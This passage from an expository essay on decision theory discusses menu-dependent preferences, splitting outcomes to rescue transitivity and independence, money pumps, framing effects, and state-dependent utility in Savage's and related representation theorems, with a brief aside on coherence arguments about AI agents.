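The four outcomes form a line, the cycle has gone, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent the ranking.

Transitivity now requires Maurice to prefer H_R to H_M, but he can never choose between them, because each version of home comes with its own alternative. He can't choose between H_R and mountaineering either, because home is H_M whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But a vendor could offer Ann a voucher valid either at eight in the morning or at eleven at night, and she would take the morning one. Her purchases show which version of coffee she prefers, while Maurice's preference has to be inferred from what he says about cowardice.

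Maurice's preferences are menu-dependent, meaning that how much he values an option depends on what else he could have had. Ordinary manners produce the same pattern. In an example that the philosopher Mamou takes from Amartya Sen, a host lets a guest choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. For a polite guest, taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange is a different outcome from taking it and leaving the host a small apple.

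Redescribing outcomes can also make preferences that seem to violate the independence axiom consistent with it. The person described earlier prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If getting nothing is worth 0 to him and $1 million is worth 1, the first preference requires $3 million to be worth less than 2 and the second requires it to be worth more than 2. This conflict can be removed by treating "nothing" as two different outcomes. Suppose getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worth −1, because he would never forgive himself, while getting nothing in any other way is still worth 0. If $3 million is worth 2.4, the even chance is worth ½ × 2.4 − ½ × 1 = 0.7, less than the sure million. The one-in-three chance is worth 0.8 and the two-in-three chance about 0.67, so one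 utility function now fits both preferences.

The new description also answers the money-pump argument against him. He paid a fee to lock in his one-in-three gamble, but as he values the outcomes, he could not have kept the same gamble for free, because refusing the sure million and then losing the toss would give him the worse kind of nothing. The locked gamble is worth 0.8 to him. The unlocked gamble, if he sticks with it to the end, is worth ⅔ × 0.7, or about 0.47, so the fee buys him something he wants.

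Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, objects that some of what people value belongs to a gamble as a whole. A sure million is attractive because every possible result is the same million, and no single result has that property by itself. Broome's answer, as Faria reports it, is that the property affects each result through feelings, such as the anxiety of someone who might end up with nothing. Broome was less comfortable with cases where nobody's feelings are involved. In a 1967 example by Peter Diamond, one of two people will get a benefit. Giving each an even chance seems fairer than simply giving it to the first, although only one person gets it either way. Broome at first counted the unfairness as part of the result and later changed his mind. Adding such features to outcomes also creates a technical problem for Savage's representation theorem, which requires the agent to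 rank acts that nobody could perform.

### Can Maurice still lose money?

Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays to swap it for a trip to Rome, then pays again to give up Rome and stay home. When the vendor offers him the mountaineering trip, staying home becomes the cowardly option, so he pays a third time. He now has the ticket he started with and has paid three times.

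Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. The last offer turns H_R into H_M before Maurice has agreed to anything, and Broome thinks rationality can't protect people against that sort of trader. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, replies that the vendor has no unfair advantage, such as knowing something that Maurice doesn't. If obeying transitivity has any practical benefit, it ought to protect people from this kind of trading. He concludes that money pumps can't justify the axioms once outcomes have been split, since a vendor deals in commodities such as trips, and "home without cowardice" isn't a commodity.

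If Maurice looks ahead and knows that the third offer is coming, he realizes that going home means ending up on a mountain, so he stops at Rome. He has made one payment, for a trip he prefers to the one he had.

Maurice also escapes the pump that Gustafsson designed for agents with foresight, in which the vendor asks for money up front to leave the customer alone. Maurice holds the mountaineering ticket. If he refuses to pay, the vendor will offer to swap it for staying home, and if he refuses that, for Rome. Maurice might think it cowardly to accept home when he could have kept the mountaineering ticket, in which case he will refuse and end up in Rome. Or he might think that his alternative to home is Rome, not mountaineering, and stay home without feeling cowardly. He prefers either result to mountaineering, so he doesn't pay. The diner, whose ranking was circular, did pay. Filipović is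 right that a short-sighted Maurice loses money, but the loss comes from his short sight. When he looks ahead, his split ranking protects him from this pump.

### The emptiness problem

Maurice has a good excuse for his cycle, but redescription works equally well with bad excuses. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is the highest return. Herb can't stand buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, or Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", the first goes to the top of his ranking and the second to the bottom. This removes the cycle, but his choices still make no sense for someone who cares only about returns.

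The recipe needs no facts about cars. Any cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A becomes

A_B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A_C

once A splits according to what it is up against. If any difference may split an outcome, no pattern of choices breaks transitivity, and the axiom forbids nothing. This is Broome's emptiness problem. He aimed it at a view that goes back to David Hume, on which reason never condemns a single preference and condemns only inconsistent combinations of them. If every combination can pass as consistent, people who hold this view have to accept that reason permits any choices at all. The economist Paul Samuelson had seen the danger in 1952. If he answered every failed axiom by moving to a more detailed space of outcomes, he wrote, his readers could regard his theories as "irrefutable and meaningless".

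Even when splitting an outcome is justified, it lets an observer make fewer predictions. If home is one outcome, an observer who has seen Maurice choose home over Rome and Rome over mountaineering can predict that he will choose home over mountaineering. That prediction is wrong, but with home split in two, the observer can't predict anything about the third choice from the first two. Faria and the philosopher Lara Buchak, whom she quotes, both count this against splitting, because a theory of choice should connect what someone does in one situation with what they would do in a similar one.

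The problem extends beyond cycles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarises the argument: whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. One such function gives the agent 1 for each action it would in fact take after the history so far, and 0 for any other action and for everything after the first departure. Without that last condition, the agent might depart once to reach a situation where it has more steps left in which to collect 1s. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which maximises expected utility if its utility function gives high value to those twitches.

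Under Shah's construction, even the voucher holder in the previous section, which paid 2 credits and ended up with the coffee it started with, did as well as it could. Its utility function need only rank "swap, swap back, coffee, 2 credits gone" highest. But in both of its contexts the voucher holder ranks coffee with 2 credits gone below coffee with none gone, so the constructed function gives it a preference it never has. The construction therefore proves that a record of behaviour alone can't show that an agent is incoherent. It doesn't show that an agent is coherent when its preferences are known in some other way, for instance because the agent has stated them.

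### Which differences may split an outcome?

The obvious remedy is to limit which differences between outcomes count. Some early proposals were very strict. Allais, the economist whose 1953 choice problem made independence controversial, would distinguish outcomes only by their money prizes, Mark Machina only by physical differences, and Sen only by differences in the world outside the mind. Faria finds all of these too strict. Under the money rule, someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays couldn't treat Saturday's shirt and Monday's as different outcomes.

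Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise the agent must be indifferent between them, which Broome calls a rational requirement of indifference. Maurice may count "home" as two outcomes if staying home after refusing the mountains really is cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse. Herb may not do the same with "Fiat", since the name of the other company on offer doesn't change what his Fiat shares will earn. This solves the emptiness problem but means giving up the Humean view, because some single preferences now count as irrational. Broome accepted this, and meant his argument to show that it is unavoidable.

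It is hard to say which differences qualify. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains and, having turned down the real ones, would feel silly. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse, as being a coward does, we must first decide whether Maurice may reasonably care about feeling silly, which is the question the rule was meant to settle. If the feeling counts, Herb's hatred of certain pairings seems to count too, and the rule needs a list of permitted feelings. If it doesn't count, Maurice has to act as though he didn't mind something he does mind, and it is unclear what he gains by doing so. These objections are strong in borderline cases like the documentary, but they don't undermine the rule where two options have no difference that anyone would defend.

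A Humean can answer that any difference the agent cares about counts. James Dreier, who took this position in 1996, added a check to stop people from inventing differences after the fact. Maurice can't choose between H_R and mountaineering, but he can ask himself whether he would rather stay home than climb if cowardice didn't come into it. If he would, his ranking is transitive and the split is legitimate. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive even after the split. On this view transitivity constrains people's preferences, including some they can never act on.

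Herb also passes the check, though. Asked whether he prefers Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, he can sincerely say yes. Mamou objects that the check also fails people it should pass. In Mamou (2017), *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, a woman called Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she chooses the mountains over home, and she loves Rome even more. But Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home, so she chooses home over Rome. Asked Maurice's question, she says that she would rather ski than stay home, and so she fails. Her preferences are still consistent, because in her case Rome is the outcome that should be split. Dreier could ask her about every such hypothetical comparison, but then she would have to form a great many preferences about situations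 that can't occur before anyone could call her rational.

Another objection to letting the agent's feelings decide is that a comparison can distort the agent's judgment. A rival option can change how someone sees an option by teaching them something about it, altering its relation to the rest of the menu, as with Maurice, or drawing attention to different features. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, adds that mere contrast can have this effect. A buyer who wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol thinks a Jaguar qualifies when he compares it with a very cheap Kia, but not when he considers it on its own. Jian uses such cases against theories that base rational choice on comparing options, but they are also a problem for redescription. Treating "a Jaguar compared with a Kia" as a separate outcome would make the buyer's choices consistent,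 but once he has bought the car the Kia is gone, and he will be driving a Jaguar that he doesn't consider a status symbol on its own. Maurice's cowardice is different because he will still have refused the mountains when he is sitting at home.

Mamou proposes that decision theory takes the description of outcomes as given and assumes that it contains everything relevant to the agent. If three outcomes capture everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are cyclic and irrational. If capturing it takes four, his preferences are fine. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and a separate theory of representation has to choose between them. This keeps people from switching descriptions halfway through an argument, a move that many bad excuses rely on, but it postpones the question of what a good description is. Filipović doubts that the missing theory can be found. If it lets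 the agent's concerns decide, Herb's four outcomes are as complete a description as Maurice's. If it overrules those concerns, the overruling determines whether the preferences count as rational.

A more practical test is whether the agent would pay to have one version of the outcome rather than the other. The man with the shirts would pay more for a ticket to wear green on Saturday than for the same ticket on Monday. No single menu offers Maurice both H_R and H_M, but he could influence which invitations he gets. If a friend is about to ask him to go mountaineering, he might buy the friend dinner to be asked to Rome instead. Herb says that he cares only about returns. If he won't pay a cent to see Renault rather than Volkswagen listed next to Fiat, splitting the outcome by context doesn't reflect any difference he cares about, and his preferences are still cyclic. If he will pay, he was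 wrong that he cares only about returns, and his preferences are odd but consistent.

The trade test rules out invented differences but allows strange tastes, which a Humean will like and Broome would not. It can also miss real concerns. Maurice might care so much about not being cowardly that he refuses to pay to avoid the invitation, because he thinks paying is itself cowardly.

### When only the words change

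Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem, published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), presents the same outcomes in two different wordings. They told students that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. A second group of 155 read that under programme C 400 people would die, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the second group, 78 per cent chose D.

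C is A reworded, and D is B reworded. The share of students choosing the certain result fell from 72 to 22 per cent because the question mentioned deaths instead of lives saved. Each student saw only one version, so the figures don't show that any individual was inconsistent. But the two groups were similar, so a gap that large means that many of the students would have chosen differently if they had seen the other version.

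The table shows what each limit implies for Maurice, for the shirts and for someone who would choose both A and D.

| Limit on splitting | Maurice | Shirts | Disease problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference must make a preference rational | Consistent if refusing the mountains is cowardly | Consistent if it is reasonable to enjoy colours by day | Inconsistent |
| Whatever the agent cares about counts | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent, unless the person cares about the wording itself |
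| The description is taken as given | Cyclic with three outcomes, consistent with four | Consistent if outcomes include the day | Consistent only if outcomes include the wording |
| The agent would pay for one version | Consistent if he would pay for a different invitation | Consistent | Inconsistent, unless the person would pay to change the words |

Mamou raises the possibility that "be saved" and "not die" aren't equivalent for the person choosing. This is hard to believe of most people. A health minister might pay to have a report say that 200 people were saved, but she would be paying for better headlines, which are a further result that she cares about. A person who agrees that the words don't matter and still chooses both A and D can't justify those choices by any difference between the outcomes. Broome's view, Dreier's view and the trade test all give the same verdict here, although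 they give different verdicts about Herb.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has nevertheless argued, in *Rational framing effects* (2022), that some effects of wording are rational. His main example is Macbeth, who prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty to the king, and prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, even though he knows that taking the throne is murdering the king. According to Bermúdez, each description draws Macbeth's attention to a real reason he has, loyalty in one case and ambition in the other, and a thoughtful person can hold both views at once in a decision this complicated. He doesn't defend the choices in the disease problem, where he thinks the wording only triggers caution about gains and boldness about losses.

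The argument is persuasive about deliberation but less so about preferences. Looking at an act under several descriptions, rather than settling for the first, is a good way to find out what is at stake in it. But if loyalty and ambition are both reasons for Macbeth, they are both reasons under either description, and he can ask how the act ranks with both in view. Bermúdez needs there to be no description under which Macbeth can weigh everything together. If there is none, Macbeth's ranking of the same future changes with how it is described, as the voucher holder's changes with the hour. Someone could charge him to join the plot while he is thinking of the throne and charge him again to leave it while he is thinking of the murder.

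### Cycles that do no harm

In the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist supposes that the description of each state of the world already contains everything the agent cares about, and asks what is then wrong with a cycle. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C moves from A to B to C and back to A. Since everything that matters is in the state, the number of laps doesn't matter, and after ten thousand laps the agent in A is exactly as well off as it was at the start.

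If each move costs a dollar and the agent minds, then "A" was the wrong description of its state. Three moves around the cycle take the agent from "A with $10" to "A with $7", which it likes less, so it would return to its starting point only if it could get $3 from nowhere. The harm therefore depends on a fact about the world that an agent can know and plan for. An agent that can't plan will lose its money, but it can also do badly when its preferences are orderly. Suppose it starts in A, likes C best, then A, then B, and can reach C only through B. If it never accepts a step down, it will never leave A.

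nostalgebraist is right about the classic pump, but Gustafsson's pump works on an agent that plans, since the diner pays up front because she foresees what she would do later. A reply to the post describes another case in which planning isn't enough. A diner whose preferences among three pizzas form a cycle picks one, and the waiter rolls a die. On a six he lets her change to the next pizza for $1 and rolls again, and on any other number he makes the pizza. Each change will probably be the last, and it gets her a pizza she likes better, so she accepts it. Once in 216 dinners the waiter rolls three sixes in a row, and she is back to her first choice with $3 gone. nostalgebraist himself suggests that the real trouble with a cycle may be that it leaves a planner with no way to say which plan is best. He regards that as a different objection from the money pump.

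Several people replied that he had started from the wrong objects, because preferences rank whole histories, past and future included, rather than states of the world at a moment. On this view, an agent content to go round its loop forever simply likes an unusual history, and its ranking of histories may contain no cycle, even if it pays for every lap. One commenter compared it to someone who wants to travel endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back. This may be wasteful, but it isn't illogical, whereas a person with cyclic preferences who has to pick one of the three cities can't settle on an answer. AI Impacts similarly argues that an airline hasn't money-pumped a passenger who pays to fly out and back, even though she ends up where she started, because she wanted the trip.

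nostalgebraist was not convinced. If outcomes were whole histories, he answered, decision theorists would have dismissed money pumps as a misunderstanding, and instead they treat them as important arguments. Nobody ever has to choose between two complete accounts of the rest of her life, and few people would know which they preferred. The axioms would also require very little. They apply to histories as units, so an agent could want something completely different at every moment of a history without breaking any of them. This is the emptiness problem again, and it arises here from making outcomes very large.

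The commenter who had proposed histories replied that nobody needs to rank them down to the last particle. People are indifferent between most histories, so a person can group together all those in which, say, she wears a red shirt next Monday and has $1,000. The shirt example groups histories this way, and someone with cyclic preferences among colours for a single Monday still loses a dollar. A money pump works only if the agent's outcomes are coarse enough for someone to trade them and the trades themselves don't change what the outcomes are worth to the agent. Both conditions hold for most people and most goods, but the second fails for Maurice because turning down an offer is part of what he cares about. Even the agent that loves its loop could be exploited if someone let it choose how to spend some later period, with the loop as one of the options, and its preferences among those options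 were cyclic.

Another reply proposed a stricter limit, arguing that it is trivial to say an agent has a utility function unless the function's input is something like the state of the world at a particular future time. This restriction blocks Shah's construction, because the agent can no longer value an exact series of actions for its own sake. But it also excludes much that people care about, such as whether a procedure was fair or whether someone kept a promise. Maurice could still count his two versions of home as different outcomes only if refusing the mountains left some trace at the later date, such as shame that he still feels on Sunday evening.

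## What the representation theorems say once context is included

If context counts as part of the outcome, someone whose preferences vary with context can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Their theorem then guarantees that she has a utility function, but her choices within each context don't fully determine it. Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from choices, is harder to apply to her.

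### One utility function for several contexts

Suppose a woman likes to joke at parties and keep quiet at funerals. Joking could have utility 1 for her and keeping quiet 0 at a party, and the reverse at a funeral. In general, if an agent's preferences in context c satisfy the axioms, it has a utility function u_c for that context. An observer can use u_c to tell how the agent ranks outcomes in c, including gambles among them, but not how outcomes compare across contexts, such as a joke at a party and silence at a funeral.

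Now suppose the woman also ranks prospects that span contexts, such as an even chance of joking at a party and of keeping quiet at a funeral, and that this wider ranking satisfies the axioms too. By the theorem, there is a utility function u(c, x) on pairs of a context and a result. Consider only the prospects whose outcomes all lie in one context c. On these, her wider ranking agrees with her ranking within c, so u(c, ·) and u_c are two utility functions for the same preferences. Two such functions can differ only by a positive affine transformation. So for each context there must be a number a_c above zero and a number b_c such that

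u(c, x) = a_c · u_c(x) + b_c.

The reverse also holds. Multiplying the utilities in each context c by any positive number a_c and then adding any number b_c changes the expected utilities of prospects inside c in the same way, so their order stays the same. Choices within contexts therefore can't determine a_c or b_c. Two contexts have four such numbers. Two can be set by choosing the zero point and unit of u, which are arbitrary, but the other two carry information about the agent.

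The weight a_c is how much a unit of satisfaction in the context counts compared with a unit elsewhere. The number b_c is the value of being in the context at all. Suppose the woman gives parties a weight of 1 and a value of 5, and funerals a weight of 4 and a value of −10.

| | Joke | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 1 × 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 × 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Funeral | 4 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 4 × 1 − 10 = −6 |

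The weight matters when one choice covers both contexts. She arrives at a house and can't tell whether the gathering is a birthday party or a wake, where she would behave as at a funeral. Joking is 1 unit better than keeping quiet at a birthday party and 4 units worse at a wake. If the probability of a wake is p, she does better to joke only when 1 − p is more than 4p, which means p is below one fifth. With equal weights, she would joke whenever p was below one half.

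The values 5 and −10 don't affect this choice, because joking doesn't change whether she is at a wake or a birthday. They matter when she can influence which context she will be in, such as when she decides whether to accept an invitation. If the value of being at a funeral were 20, she would go to as many as she could, but she would behave there exactly as she does now.

The axioms require that some weights and values exist, but not any particular ones. A woman who can't compare a good joke at a party with a respectful silence at a funeral may satisfy every axiom within each context and still violate completeness across them. The formula also doesn't constrain someone who treats every choice as a new context, which is the emptiness problem again.

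The formula doesn't help with the voucher holder, whose ranking of the same cup of coffee shifts between ten and eleven. The theorem yields one utility function over futures for context A and another for context B. No single function can represent the holder's preferences in both contexts, and the theorem doesn't relate the two functions.

### Savage's states, acts and results

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the probability of each outcome. In Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the agent doesn't know which of several possible states of the world is the actual one. The agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state.

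Savage's example is a man making an omelet. He has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If he breaks the sixth into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet in the state where it is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs in the state where it is rotten. He could instead break it into a saucer, which leaves him a saucer to wash in either state, or throw it away, which wastes a good egg in the first state. His choice reflects both how likely he thinks it is that the egg is good and how much he minds washing a saucer.

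Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of a rich enough set of acts satisfies his postulates, there is one probability function p and a utility function u such that, for any acts f and g,

f ≿ g exactly when Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s)),

where f(s) is the result of f in state s and the sums run over the states. When there are infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum. The probabilities are unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

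In *Context-dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu divide Savage's proof into two stages. Savage first gets the probabilities from bets. An agent that would rather win a prize if E happens than if F happens thinks E more likely. He then measures the utility of a result by finding a bet that the agent likes as much. If John, the man with the eggs, is indifferent between a five-egg omelet for sure and a bet with a 70 per cent chance of the best result and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the omelet has utility 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

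To use a prize as a measure in this way, Savage needs it to be worth the same in every state. His third postulate, P3, partly ensures this by requiring the agent to rank results the same way in every state. If the agent prefers result x for sure to result y for sure, it must also prefer "x if E, and otherwise h" to "y if E, and otherwise h", for every event E that it thinks possible and for any h.

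Context-dependent preferences violate P3 when the states include the contexts. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022) give the example of a fur coat, which is better in cold weather, and a short-sleeved shirt, which is better in hot weather. If an agent prefers a guaranteed coat to a guaranteed shirt, P3 requires it to prefer the coat in hot weather too, and if it prefers a guaranteed shirt, P3 requires it to prefer the shirt even in cold weather. One fixed utility for each garment therefore can't represent an agent whose preference changes with the weather.

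### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage saw this difficulty and avoided it by describing results more fully. In another of his examples, a woman buys either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet for a picnic without knowing whether there will be water nearby. "Owning a racquet" is a poor choice of result because its value depends on the location. Savage instead uses results such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racquet while the friends swim. P3 holds again when every result includes its context.

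But Savage's proof requires that the agent could have any result in any state. To measure the utility of the swim, Savage needs an act that gives a refreshing swim for certain, even when the picnic is nowhere near water. Gaifman and Liu point out that his omelet example has the same defect, since it needs an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. If the results are "tea in context A", "coffee in context A" and so on, the agent has to rank an act that gives "tea in context A" when context B holds.

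Such acts soon outnumber the real ones. With two contexts and two drinks there are four results, and 4 × 4 = 16 ways to assign a result to each context. Only 2 × 2 = 4 of these give each context a result that could happen there. With three contexts the proportion falls to 1 in 27, however many drinks there are. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* discusses three approaches to these "incoherent acts" and judges each unsatisfactory, because each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

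The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the best-known case in a letter to Savage, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a collection of essays sixteen years later (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). In Aumann's example, a man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Money may be worth much less to him if she dies, so his bets on the operation are a poor guide to what he thinks of her chances.

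Savage's method would replace "$100" with two outcomes, "$100 with his wife alive" and "$100 as a widower". The theorem then requires an act that gives the man $100 and a living wife in the state where the operation kills her. Savage was prepared to accept this, and replied that he could contemplate the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health.

That answer keeps the mathematics intact, but a preference involving a wife who is both dead and well is hard to connect with anything the husband could choose or even clearly imagine. This problem is worse than the one with Maurice's two versions of staying home, because each of those versions could happen, even though Maurice could never choose between them.

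Gaifman and Liu offer a partial repair. For problems with finitely many acts, events and results, they need only two prizes that the agent could have in every state, such as a sum of money and nothing. They get the probabilities from bets with those two prizes, as Savage did. They then give each real act a utility directly, by finding a bet between the two prizes that the agent likes as much. If John likes breaking the egg into a saucer exactly as much as a 60 per cent chance of the better prize, that act has utility 0.6, and nobody has to imagine a good omelet made with a rotten egg. The theory no longer covers some infinite problems, but this is a small loss. A larger problem is that the two prizes still have to be worth the same in every state, and in Aumann's example the value of money to the man depends on the state.

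### The husband's bets

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers several versions of the husband, whom he calls Mr Smith. In each, Mr Smith has definite probabilities and maximises expected utility, and his wife wants to learn from his bets what he, as a surgeon, thinks of her chances.

One version of Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died. If she survives her operation, x dollars are worth x to him, and if she dies they are worth √x. He thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. He can choose one of two bets, each with a $100 prize. The first pays if the operation succeeds and a one-in-five draw also comes up, which has a probability of 1/10. The second pays if the operation fails. The first is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him and the second ½ × √100 = 5, so he chooses the first, as if he thought it more likely to pay. If the prize is $9, the first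 is worth 0.9 and the second ½ × √9 = 1.5, so he chooses the second, and his apparent beliefs change with the size of the prize.

Savage's fourth postulate, P4, forbids this. It requires an agent who would rather bet on E than on F for one prize to do so for any other prize. Mr Smith violates P4, but he satisfies P3 because he always prefers more money to less. Baccelli thinks that P4 is a condition on the measuring technique, not a requirement of rationality. He is surely right, because it is not irrational to become more careful with money after a death.

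Another version of Mr Smith would give up the world for prayer if his wife died, and would then prefer less money to more. To him, x dollars are worth x if she lives and −x if she dies. He thinks she has a two-thirds chance of surviving, so he still prefers a guaranteed dollar to nothing, because 2/3 − 1/3 is above zero. But a dollar that he gets only if she dies is worth −1/3 to him, less than a dollar that he gets only if something impossible happens. Anyone who infers his beliefs from his bets has to conclude that he thinks the impossible event is more likely than her death. His preferences violate P3, as those of the fur coat's owner do.

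### Two sets of beliefs behind the same choices

Savage's postulates exclude both of these husbands, but not every agent whose utility depends on the state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows that an agent's preferences can satisfy every postulate and still not determine its probabilities.

Take a prize that an agent can win in context A or in context B. The table gives two accounts of the agent.

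| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Prize in A | Prize in B | Bet on A | Bet on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Unequal chances | 1/5 | 4/5 | 25 | 6.25 | 5 | 5 |

On one account, the agent thinks contexts A and B are equally likely and cares about the prize equally in both. On the other, it thinks B is four times as likely as A and cares about the prize a quarter as much in B as in A. Every bet is worth the same on both accounts, so the agent makes the same choices.

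The construction works for any number of states. Start with probabilities p, all above zero, and a utility function u that doesn't depend on the state, and pick any other probabilities q that are also above zero. Then let the utility of result x in state s be

u_s(x) = u(x) · p(s) / q(s).

Multiplying by q(s) gives back p(s)u(x), so every act has the same expected utility as before. In the table, the prize in A is worth 10 × 0.5/0.2 = 25 and the prize in B is worth 10 × 0.5/0.8 = 6.25.

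Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only because it restricts the representation to utility functions that are the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni, quoted by Baccelli, calls this restriction a convention. The axioms don't imply it, and it doesn't affect any choice.

Baccelli adapts a 1990 example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, in which the convention depends on a choice of currency. Suppose a dollar buys one euro if E happens and half a euro if it doesn't, and the agent is indifferent between winning a dollar if E happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. Someone who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both cases concludes that E has probability 1/2. But a euro is worth one dollar if E happens and two dollars if it doesn't, so the agent would pay twice as much for a bet that wins a euro if E doesn't happen as for one that wins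 a euro if it does. Someone who assumes that a euro is worth the same in both cases therefore concludes that E has probability 1/3. The agent's preferences are not strange, and there is no more reason to treat the dollar's value as constant than the euro's.

The ambiguity can be serious for someone who needs to know the beliefs. Suppose Mr Smith is equally willing to bet on his wife's survival or on her death. If he would value money equally whether or not she survives, he thinks she has an even chance. If he would value it half as much as a widower, he thinks her chance is only 1/3, because 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 × ½. His bets are the same in both cases, so his wife couldn't learn his estimate from them if she were deciding whether to have the operation. In a more extreme example from 2015, Baccelli imagined an election expert who expects a candidate to win but has no reason to bet on him, because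 she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards.

The ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to predict which bets the agent will accept. Insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and Baccelli notes that this causes them no particular problem.

An observer of the woman at the door faces the same ambiguity. If we treat the birthday and the wake as states, the expected utility of a plan that gives result x_c in each context c is

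Σ p_c [a_c u_c(x_c) + b_c].

Her choices between plans reveal only the products p_c · a_c, up to a common factor. If she keeps quiet, an observer can't tell whether it's because she thinks a wake is likely or because she thinks joking at one would be dreadful. The b_c terms add the same amount to every plan, so these choices reveal nothing about them.

Wakker and Zank's *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999) proves a version of Savage's theorem for money that lets utility depend on the state. It still assumes that more money is better in every state, but this isn't enough to identify the probabilities.

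### What would separate beliefs from values

Choices among ordinary acts reveal only the products of probability and utility, so the analyst needs other data to identify either factor. Karni and Schmeidler have the agent rank lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, as well as acts. The theorist stipulates the lotteries' probabilities, for example an even chance of state A with the prize or state B without it. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, a note that generalises their result, requires both rankings to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to agree about prizes within each state.

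In the example in the table, the agent's bets show that the products for A and B are equal. Suppose that, when asked about lotteries with stipulated chances, it values the prize four times as much in A as in B. Then it must think A is a quarter as likely as B, so its probabilities are 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B. In the joint formula, the second ranking gives the weights, and dividing the products by those weights gives the relative probabilities.

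Nobody can offer Mr Smith a lottery in which a coin decides whether his wife lives, so his ranking of such lotteries has to come from what he says. In his 2015 paper, Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to let preferences extend beyond choices, which is a problem for economists who accept only choices as evidence. The lotteries are still easier to imagine than Savage's acts, because each possible result is a coherent situation in which his wife is either alive or dead and he has some amount of money.

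The other source of evidence is the agent's influence over the states, which decision theorists call moral hazard. If Mr Smith could slightly raise his wife's chances by finding a better surgeon, his efforts would show how much he values one state over the other. To measure the weights, suppose an agent doesn't mind which context it is in when neither contains a prize. Someone offers it one prize in A and some number of prizes in B, and watches which context it tries to bring about. If it stops trying to influence the context when B has four prizes, then four prizes in B are worth as much to it as one in A.

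Drèze proves a theorem of this kind, in which the agent can bring about any of a set of probabilities by means the theorist can't observe. If the agent can shift the probabilities in every direction, its choices determine the set uniquely. If the agent can shift them only in some directions, its choices determine the set only partly, and Drèze suggests turning to hypothetical preferences again.

In 2019 Baccelli challenged the common view that behaviour alone can reveal an agent's beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs. He argues that an observer can sometimes identify beliefs without such influence, and that identifying beliefs from choices is harder under expected utility than under rival theories. If so, probabilities are hardest to recover from the choices of agents who satisfy Savage's postulates.

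*Living without state-independence of utilities* takes a different approach. It keeps utility the same in every state and adds a "situation-dependent factor" to the probabilities and utilities, which captures how states and results affect each other. The coat then always has the same basic utility, and the factor accounts for the weather. This may be a natural description of someone who likes coats as such, but it is odd for a man who stops caring about money after his wife dies, because his desire for money has itself changed.

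### Ranking propositions

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids impossible acts by giving up the division into states, acts and results. The agent instead ranks propositions, claims that could be true or false, by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem, so people call the theory Jeffrey–Bolker.

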